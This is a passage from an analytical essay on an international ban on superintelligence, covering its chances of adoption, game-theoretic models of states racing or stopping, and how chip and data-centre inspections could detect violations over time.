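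Experts are much less doubtful about smaller steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows how fast a government can act against a particular product. Agreeing with a rival to give up a whole technology is much harder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted MIRI's treaty and think it would work if governments implemented it today, but even they accept that the political will does not yet exist (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial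 Superintelligence*, 2026).

### How long treaties take

Past arms control treaties offer a rough check on whether a ban could be adopted in the next few years. India called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and a partial test ban came into force in 1963. Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Britain proposed a separate convention on biological weapons in 1968, and it came into force in 1975. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the US and China, have not.

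The successful treaties took seven to twelve years from an early proposal, but they do not show how often proposals succeed. Estimating that rate would require counting failures too, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. The estimate would depend heavily on which proposals were considered serious.

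A closer comparison is a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021) put the chance that the United States would sign one before 2031 at 5%. The United States might be more willing to give up superintelligence, which could turn on its owner in a way that autonomous weapons are not expected to. But it would also lose far more commerce and military power by doing so.

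### What can move the odds

The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how suddenly the odds can change. Talks had dragged on for years when the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962, and they signed the treaty the following August. An AI disaster might have a similar effect. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. This implies a roughly 30% chance by 2035. Over 70% of the specialists whom Brandt and Segal surveyed thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, while only 44% thought protests would. More than half thought a conflict between the US and China would make it less coherent.

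The next US president takes office in January 2029, so the 9% forecast for an agreement before 2029 covers only the Trump administration. The winner of the 2028 election could be much more willing to negotiate, or less.

A campaign for a ban can raise or lower the chance that one is adopted. Miotti and colleagues expect each lawmaker who speaks out to make it easier for the next to do so. Their critics reply that fear of AI helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, and that governments convinced of AI's power might race to build it.

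Campaigning before a disaster may raise the chance of a ban only if a disaster follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance of a major incident, and that the chance of a ban being adopted is 10% if the incident happens and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a ban is then 3.7%. If drafting a treaty and briefing officials in advance raises the 10% to 15%, the overall chance rises to 5.2%, even though this work makes no difference if there is no incident.

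### The change that a campaign makes

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of an effective ban from 2% to 4% and lowers the chance of no ban by the same two percentage points. In the running example, each point moved from "no ban" to "effective ban" lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.15 points, so the campaign lowers it by 0.3 points. Using the full 4% would give 0.6 points, but that would credit the campaign with the 2% chance of a ban that existed without it.

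A reduction of 0.3 percentage points is small but valuable. If the catastrophe were extinction, it would save about 25 million of the people now alive, on average. At $50 million a year for five years, that is $10 a life. But the same calculation makes every other project that might reduce the risk look good too. If $250 million of technical safety research would lower the risk by 0.4 points, the research would be a better use of the money.

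ControlAI doesn't say how likely a ban would be without the extra money, which is half of what this calculation needs. If that chance is close to zero, the first $50 million a year buys ten percentage points at $5 million each, and the next $450 million buys another twenty at $22.5 million each. If it is already 8%, the first $50 million buys only two points, at $25 million each.

A campaign's side effects matter more when it is estimated to add less to the chance of an effective ban. If spending $500 million a year added 30 percentage points to that chance, it would lower the risk in the example by 4.5 points, more than any possible increase in the chance of a partial ban could cancel. If it added 0.3 points, it would lower the risk by 0.045 points, and a campaign that also made a partial ban one point more likely would do more harm than good.

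## When states gain by stopping and when they gain by cheating

In the running example, somebody cheats on a third of the bans that every capable state has joined. If cheating were twice as common, the attempt would have a 5% chance of producing an effective ban and a 10% chance of producing one that somebody cheats on, and it would raise the risk of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points. If somebody cheated on only one in fifteen of these bans, the attempt would lower the risk by 1 percentage point.

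States are less likely to cheat if they expect to be caught, but some agreements hold because nobody wants to cheat. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would rather stop together, so an agreement needs enforcement. A stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating but can each catch a rabbit alone. In this situation, each side prefers to stop as long as it is confident that the other will, so an agreement mostly needs to provide that confidence.

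Many sceptics think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium around superintelligence looked "extremely unstable" because breaking out would be so easy and rewarding.

The formal work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams that trade safety for speed. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. In one case, two teams have random abilities, neither knows its own or its rival's, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If ability and caution affect speed equally, the chance of disaster is 50% with two such teams and 80% with five. If the two teams are half as hostile to each other, it falls to zero. A supporter of a ban would dispute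 the model's assumptions that no team can decline to build the AI and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival.

### The payoffs of racing and stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, allows catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Two of the seven work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Their model has two states, each of which chooses once whether to race or stop. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a winner that stopped has none. Four other quantities matter:

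- The lead is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, uses the same scale and falls on both states, whichever of them caused it.
- Uncertainty, σ, is the amount of luck in the race. The more there is, the less a lead or a burst of speed is worth.

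If s is a state's level of safety (1 for stopping, 0.85 for racing), its expected payoff is:

chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s) × C] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s) × C]

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−lead/σ)). A state that races while its rival stops multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the two states are level and σ is 0.1, racing raises that state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

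If W is 1 and C is 3, the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is three times the gap between victory and defeat. A government with those values would prefer certain defeat to a gamble between victory and catastrophe if the risk of catastrophe were above 25%.

The payoffs for two level states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, are as follows.

| C | Both stop | Race while the rival stops | Stop while the rival races | Both race |
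|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each ends up with 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both stopped. When C is 3, a state does best by copying its rival. When C is 10, it does best by stopping even if its rival races, although in that case the advantage is small.

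### Four situations

To find where the behaviour changes, Roussel and colleagues set the payoffs from racing and stopping equal and solve for C. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. If its rival stops, the state should stop too once C reaches

(W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If its rival races, it should stop once C reaches

(0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

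With the same W and σ as before, the results are:

| State | Stops if the rival stops, from C = | Stops even if the rival races, from C = |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, 0.2 ahead | 0 | 1.35 |
| Follower, 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The paper names the four situations that result. In "Preemption", both states race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe. Evenly matched states are in this situation when C is below 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in "Trust", the stag hunt, where a mutual stop and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, they are in "Safe Harmony", where each stops without needing a promise from the other.

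"Subversion" arises only when one state is ahead. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, so it has little to gain from carelessness and stops once C reaches 1.35, even if the follower doesn't. The follower can win only by taking risks, so it keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between these values only the leader stops, which is one way a ban could end up restraining only the more careful state. Above 3.6 both stop, and because the leader would have stopped anyway, the follower doesn't need assurance that it will. A clear lead makes a mutual stop harder to reach when C is low, but removes the need for trust once C is moderately high.

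These thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. For level states, doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing does less to improve the odds of victory. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The model uses the same number for the speed a state gains by being careless. If that number is 30%, a mutual stop is stable once C reaches only 0.6, but a state doesn't gain by stopping alone until C reaches 21, because a rival that takes twice the risk is also much faster.

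### A ban is not a slower race

The model's most serious problem as a guide to bans is that somebody still builds superintelligence when both states stop. The chances of winning and losing always add up to 100%, and a "moratorium" means that both sides proceed with perfect safety until one of them wins. Two evenly matched states therefore each value a mutual stop at 0.5, the same as a coin toss for the prize. Under a real ban, nobody would get the prize while the ban lasted, and a state that stopped alone would have no chance of a safe victory.

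To adapt the model, let H be the value each state places on a world where nobody has superintelligence, and suppose that a state racing alone is sure to finish. That state expects 0.85 − 0.15 × C from cheating, so a mutual halt is stable if H is at least that much. If H is 0.5, C has to reach 2.3 instead of 1.6 for the halt to be stable. If H is 0.2, because a government badly wants what superintelligence could give it, C has to reach 4.3.

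In this version, a state never gains by stopping alone. If its rival races, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whether or not the state races too, and racing gives it a half share of the chance of a safe victory. "Safe Harmony" no longer occurs between evenly matched states, and a high C can at most turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches much the same result with a model in which nothing happens if nobody builds. The race becomes a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe is higher than

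gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

A state gains by stopping when the risk of catastrophe is above a crossover point, and by cheating when it is below. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, both compared with a world without superintelligence, the crossover is 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the crossover is 10%. The essay partly responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence needs a risk well above 50%, and it points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Ash's figure seems too high for anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than victory is good. But Amodei and Musk don't decide whether a state cheats, and a government might think its own project is safer than average.

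In a stag hunt, each side should stop only if it is confident enough that the other will. When C is 3, a state level with its rival in the original model should stop if it thinks the rival is at least 48% likely to do so. With a real halt and H at 0.5, that threshold rises to 81%, but raising C to 6 lowers it to 44%. Governments that are more afraid of losing control can therefore stop with less reliable monitoring.

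### Fear of a careless rival

Roussel and colleagues assume that both racers are equally careless, but governments rarely see their rivals as equally careless. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a state which believes it is the more careful one has an additional reason to race, called the saviour premium. This premium equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of keeping control, so such a state becomes keener to win as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

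Suppose the rival's project carries a 30% risk instead of 15% but is no faster, and C is still 3. In the version with a real halt, a state has to be 87% sure that its rival will stop, up from 81%. The mutual halt is still stable, because the extra risk matters to a state only if it fears that its rival will cheat.

Tan also makes the broader claim that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. The leader's and follower's payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when Tan compares them. In a nuclear standoff it doesn't cancel, because a country that holds its fire may survive. The algebra is correct, but the follower's payoff is what a state gets after its rival has deployed, and the model has no outcome in which both wait. It confirms that stopping alone is unattractive but doesn't show whether a mutual stop would hold.

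One of Tan's remedies, guaranteeing the follower a share S of the prize, also applies to a ban. The value at which deploying first becomes worthwhile is then proportional to 1 / (1 − 2S), so a quarter share doubles that value and a half share removes the incentive to deploy first. Such a promise is hard to make credible, because a state with superintelligence might be strong enough to break it.

### When states choose more than once

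A government that joins a ban can reconsider every year and watch what its rival does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examine both a single choice and a repeated one. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. Each can proceed at a baseline pace or accelerate, and if either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm d. If x is a cautious country's chance of finishing first against an accelerating one, a single choice is a prisoner's dilemma when

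(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > d

Otherwise it is a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game. The left side is how much a country raises its expected prize by accelerating against a cautious rival. With the prize, odds and 15% risk from the model of two evenly matched states, the switch comes when the loss from catastrophe is about 2.1, close to the thresholds above. In the RAND model, too, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate. Like Roussel's model, it compares a slow race with a fast one and doesn't include a true halt.

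In the repeated version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does both countries earn something from ordinary progress. Each country can therefore stay cautious until the other accelerates, then punish it by accelerating permanently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 3 units in expected prizes and the shared harm is 1, which would make a single choice a prisoner's dilemma. Before AGI arrives, mutual caution earns each country 0.2 units a round more than mutual racing does, and a country that accelerates alone earns 0.5 more. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, the threat of punishment keeps both cautious. If the chance is 50%, each gains by cheating, because there may be no later round in which to punish it.

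Abraham and colleagues treat this chance as constant. It would probably rise during a ban if methods and hardware kept improving, so an agreement that relied on punishment would weaken as superintelligence came within reach. This is a good reason for a ban to stop research early, while a state that cheated would still need years to build superintelligence.

Repeated choice can also help by letting one state lead by example. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms each decide when to stop for good, while further progress keeps adding to the risk of a disaster that ends both their profits. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will want to follow. In a one-shot game the rival could not respond, so a firm that stopped alone would only lose by it. If firms learn of a stop too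 slowly, endless racing can become self-enforcing. If each firm is sufficiently convinced that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

A state's stop would be easier to reverse than the stops in that model. A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger from outrunning safety research is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when the danger is high enough, racing no longer is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

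A ban requires information about whether a rival has stopped. The model by Armstrong and colleagues deals with a different kind of transparency, in which teams know one another's abilities. This raises the chance of disaster for the two hostile teams from 50% to 67%, because knowing how close the race is tempts them to cut corners.

### How much a cheat can expect to gain

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements enforced through the chips themselves. They propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for or block forbidden work. To see whether states would keep such an agreement, they give continued cooperation a value of 1, and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Let U be the value of winning, r the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and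 w the first cheat's chance of winning that race. Neither side gains by cheating if

U × (1 − r) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie's example assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation (U) and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10% (r). Under those assumptions, cheating is worse than cooperating if the cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. They think fast detection would keep it well below that, since the other side could start racing before the cheat had built much of a lead. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit drops to 56% at a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the risk would have to be about a third to raise the limit to 75%.

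If the risk r is higher than 1 − 1/U, even a state that is certain to win doesn't gain by cheating. For a U of 1.5 the threshold is 33%, so a government that believed the risk was 40% would have no reason to cheat even if nobody could catch it. The report prints this threshold as 1/U, which doesn't follow from its own condition.

Whether an agreement holds depends heavily on U. A U of 1.5 means that states mostly want to keep what they have. In Roussel's model, victory for one of two evenly matched states is worth twice as much as a mutual stop, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, Aarne and Petrie's condition would allow that state at most a 59% chance of winning, so the agreement would fail. In Roussel's model, a stop is stable with similar numbers only if catastrophe is considerably worse than defeat. An agreement can therefore become stable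 if governments care less about winning or fear losing control more.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the benefits of racing to AGI may be smaller than its advocates suppose and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that such a large advantage would also make the race more dangerous, since rivals might go to war to prevent a defeat. In the condition above, anyone who assumes a higher U should probably assume a higher r as well.

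A state that is far ahead may refuse to join. With a U of 1.5 and a 10% risk, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race expects 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. A 17% risk would be enough to change its mind, as would concessions from the follower worth 8% of the agreement's value. The cost of monitoring also affects whether states cooperate. In Gan's model, where each side still gains by advancing secretly, halving that cost lets the two countries keep cooperating through the 31st month, while doubling it prevents them from cooperating at all.

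### The argument that a pause is impossible

The 2026 essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* holds that no self-preserving state could rationally stop, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. The argument goes roughly as follows:

- States keep agreements because a cheat will suffer later. At some level of capability an AI lead becomes self-reinforcing, and whoever gets there first has won for good. Nobody is left to punish the winner.
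- Nobody can catch the cheat in time, because a forbidden project can look exactly like safety research or ordinary narrow AI until it crosses that level.
- Nobody can know the probability that a rival is cheating, so a state should minimise its largest possible regret. A state that stops might miss a prize of enormous value, while the costs of cheating are limited, so it should cheat.
- Every state can see that its rivals face the same incentives, so the agreement unravels before it has begun.

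The claim about punishment is partly right. A decisive victory would put the winner beyond retaliation, and in the RAND model the threat of retaliation weakens when the game may end soon. But the essay goes too far in saying that cooperation needs some chance of the game going on for ever. In the RAND model, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, yet cooperation can still hold while it is unlikely to arrive in the next round. In a stag hunt, a mutual stop doesn't need punishment.

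Whether a state could hide a project for long enough depends on chips, power supplies and spies as much as on game theory. Even if it could, undetected cheating would be attractive only if the state wanted the outcome. If it lost control of its superintelligence, it would gain nothing, and its people would die or be disempowered along with everyone else.

This possibility also changes the regret calculation. In the version where a real halt is worth 0.5, victory 1 and defeat 0, a state that stops has a regret of at most 0.5. It reaches that maximum if its rival also stops and it could have won safely by cheating, or if its rival cheats and it gave up an even chance of winning. A state that cheats against an honest rival and then loses control has a regret of 0.5 + C, so minimax regret favours stopping whenever C is above zero. The essay reaches the opposite conclusion because it treats victory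 as a clear reward. Its conclusion would hold if missing victory were worse than extinction, but few governments are likely to value victory that highly.

The essay's author has replied that the danger turns winning into a lottery but doesn't make cheating any easier to detect, and that a pause would leave the field to the most reckless. The second point is a strong one. In the version with a real halt, a state gains by cheating if it believes that its own project has a risk of losing control below

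(1 − H) / (1 + C)

The break-even risk is 12.5% if H is 0.5 and C is 3, and about 7% if C is 6. A government that puts the risk at 30% will keep the agreement, but one that is equally averse to extinction and thinks its own engineers have reduced the risk to 2% will not. If several states can build superintelligence, whether the ban holds depends on the one with the lowest estimate of the risk.

A government's incentive to cheat therefore depends on whether it expects to keep control of the AI it builds. If every capable government doubts this strongly enough, a mutual stop can be stable even with imperfect monitoring. If even one does not, the ban depends on catching that government if it cheats, and the essay's claim about secrecy becomes crucial.

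Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing, and cite expert warnings, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them how governments would weigh a catastrophe against victory, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he thinks the prize is very large. The balance would also shift during a ban, because every advance in safety research would lower the risk of losing control that a state expected to face if it cheated. A state that had kept the agreement out of fear might then be tempted to break it, perhaps long before the risk was low enough for anyone to want the ban lifted.

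## Detecting violations over the life of a ban

A government can cheat on a ban in secret only if it can hide the equipment and people it needs, which would be very hard at present. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 AI chips for four to six months to train its GPT-6 Astra model, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park, according to the statistician William Fithian in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. But a ban might have to last for decades, and a project too big to hide when the ban starts might be small enough to hide 15 years later.

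### What inspectors can see

Chips are the easiest part to control because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies and that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that goes into advanced AI chips. Even legal manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). A secret factory for frontier chips is therefore unlikely for now, and a cheat would have to use chips that already exist or divert them from legal production.

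Large data centres are also conspicuous. A group of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about 130 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above that size, mostly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

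Sales records can fill part of the gap. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the facilities for only 15% of the total. It attributed 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. A tenth of those last 3.4 million chips would be more than Fithian thinks OpenAI used for Astra. However, Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments with legal powers and spies would find many more sites.

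A secret project needs skilled people, although they are harder to count than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research. Intelligence agencies could notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing, and anyone working on the project might reveal it.

Anthropic is less confident. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote in a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). This fits the evidence about data centres, because a satellite can show that a building is full of computers but not what they are computing. A ban therefore needs inspectors both to find the chips and to check what they are used for.

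### How the MIRI agreement would work

Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Their draft agreement sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
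| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. The paper describes restricting capabilities as preferable, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The paper sets the limit below the level it describes as dangerous, partly to allow for better algorithms.

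Because inspectors can't observe a FLOP total from outside, the agreement would control the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so anyone who obeyed the chip limit could not practically break the training limit. The parties would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and halt production wherever tracking was impossible.

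Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Most would be running finished models for customers (inference), which the agreement allows. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so one option is to slow the connections down. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second between server racks with ones that carry 100 megabytes, a 4,000-fold cut. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring built into the chips, secure enough to resist a state, is two to five years away.

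Monitoring can fail for political reasons even if the technology works. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states might stop trusting the checks if they think subversion is likely enough. As a last resort, they could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips are off. This would be reliable, but it would also end the AI services people already use, giving governments a strong reason to abandon the agreement.

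The agreement is weakest against undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find 100,000 chips in one place and probably fairly easy to find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 10,000 could do about 300 times that much computation in a year. They don't expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to be dangerous with current algorithms, but a site near the edge of what satellites can detect could go far beyond the limit's intended margin of safety.

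Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion after reviewing eight proposals. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first, followed later by tracking new chips or supervising declared ones. They add that if no new chips escape tracking, inspectors have to find the hidden stock only once, at the start. A thorough search in the first months would therefore be worth more than the same effort later.

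Some detection methods depend less on the size of a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and custody records for chips could expose a project even if it were split among small clusters. Inspectors could compare data centres with their building plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising mechanisms for enforcing the agreement's restrictions on research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan to put American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with access to code and internal messages. These methods would burden researchers more than counting chips does.

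The draft also has an executive council approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus. Its only members at first would be the US and China, the two countries that most need watching. As worded, this would apparently let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with its own satellites and spies, and a refusal would give the other reason for suspicion.

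### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Their plan would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which lack some of the operations that training requires. Some of these chips could have an approved model built permanently into their circuits.

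In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus "maybe 10 years". Both figures assume that the US and China want to pause as long as each can verify that the other has paused, which is a more favourable case than the average one in an expected-value calculation.

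The plan has an advantage over monitoring general-purpose chips indefinitely. As the old chips leave service, the world would lose much of its capacity to train a frontier model, and a government that decided to cheat would first have to rebuild it. Inspectors would also have less to check, since inference-only chips aren't practical for training. Customers would keep their existing AI services, so the pause would cost less to maintain than one that switched the chips off.

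The early years are harder because, until the new chips arrive in quantity, inspectors would have to find and monitor the old ones with tools that Fithian says are still in development. The English version of the op-ed, in Mint, says that countries might not sustain a pause without a complete enough census of existing chips. Fithian expects the census to succeed because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities. That should work well for companies, but a government with a secret project controls its own tax records, so foreign inspectors would need other evidence.

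Fithian also argues that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which would make it very hard to cheat enough to advance the frontier. This is good evidence about the first few years of a pause, but it becomes weaker if better methods let far fewer chips do the same work.

### A yearly chance of failure

The example in the second section gives a ban a single chance of evasion, but a ban runs that risk every year. Let h be the yearly hazard, meaning the chance that a ban which has held so far fails in the next year. A ban fails here if a secret project goes unnoticed for long enough to succeed. If h is constant, the chance that the ban lasts n years is:

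(1 − h)^n

The table shows how quickly small yearly risks add up. The last column assumes the ban must last 20 years and applies the resulting chance of evasion to the running example, in which every capable state joins in 15% of cases.

| Yearly hazard | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 40 years | Effect of the attempt on catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% | −0.6 points |
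| 3% | 74% | 54% | 30% | +0.5 points |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1% | +2.0 points |

A hazard of 2% gives a ban a two-thirds chance of lasting 20 years, which is the break-even figure in the original example. This calculation treats a ban that fails in its nineteenth year as no better than one that fails in its first, even though the first 18 years might have given researchers time to make superintelligence safer. If they needed only ten years, a ban with a 3% hazard would have a 74% chance of lasting long enough.

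The same reasoning applies to the estimate for the hardwired pause. A pause that is more likely than not to last ten years must have an average hazard below about 7% a year. At 7%, it would have only a 23% chance of lasting 20 years, so a plan that works well enough for a decade can still be a poor way to enforce a permanent ban.

The hazard itself depends on how often governments start secret projects and how often inspectors miss them. Suppose a project needs three years and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it in each of them. The chance that it stays hidden is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If there is a 24% chance each year that some government starts such a project, the hazard is 24% of 12.5%, or 3%. (No project could finish in the first three years, which are safer.)

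The hazard depends heavily on how long the project takes and how easily it can be discovered. If it needs only one year, it has a 50% chance of staying hidden and the hazard rises to 12%. The hazard also rises to about 12% if the project still needs three years but is small enough that the yearly chance of discovery falls from 50% to 20%. Better detection exposes more projects and also reduces the number started, because governments that expect to be caught will start fewer.

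The 12.5% figure also assumes that the chance of detection each year is independent of earlier years, which is optimistic. If inspectors miss a site because they don't know where to look, they will probably miss it again. Suppose half of all projects are careless, with a 90% chance of discovery each year, and half are well hidden, with a 10% chance. The average in the first year is still 50%, but more than a third of projects would survive for three years, and the hazard would be almost 9%. Inspectors could therefore catch most careless cheats and still learn little about the careful ones.

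### What past treaties suggest

The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. The case shows that a superpower can keep a very large illegal programme going for more than 15 years, even after a deadly accident, and that its employees may stay silent. It doesn't show that inspection fails, because the convention had no inspectors.

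Nuclear safeguards have worked better. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its main weakness has been in detecting undeclared work. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency inspected its declared sites, and inspectors learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity in countries that accept them.

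The agency's board has formally found six members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. One of them, North Korea, went on to build a bomb. That is one success in the 56 years since the treaty came into force, or slightly under 2% a year, close to the break-even hazard in the example. A single case is very weak evidence, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 10%. Inspectors had caught North Korea in 1992, when they found that its declarations about plutonium were inconsistent, but detection without an effective response did not stop it from building a bomb.

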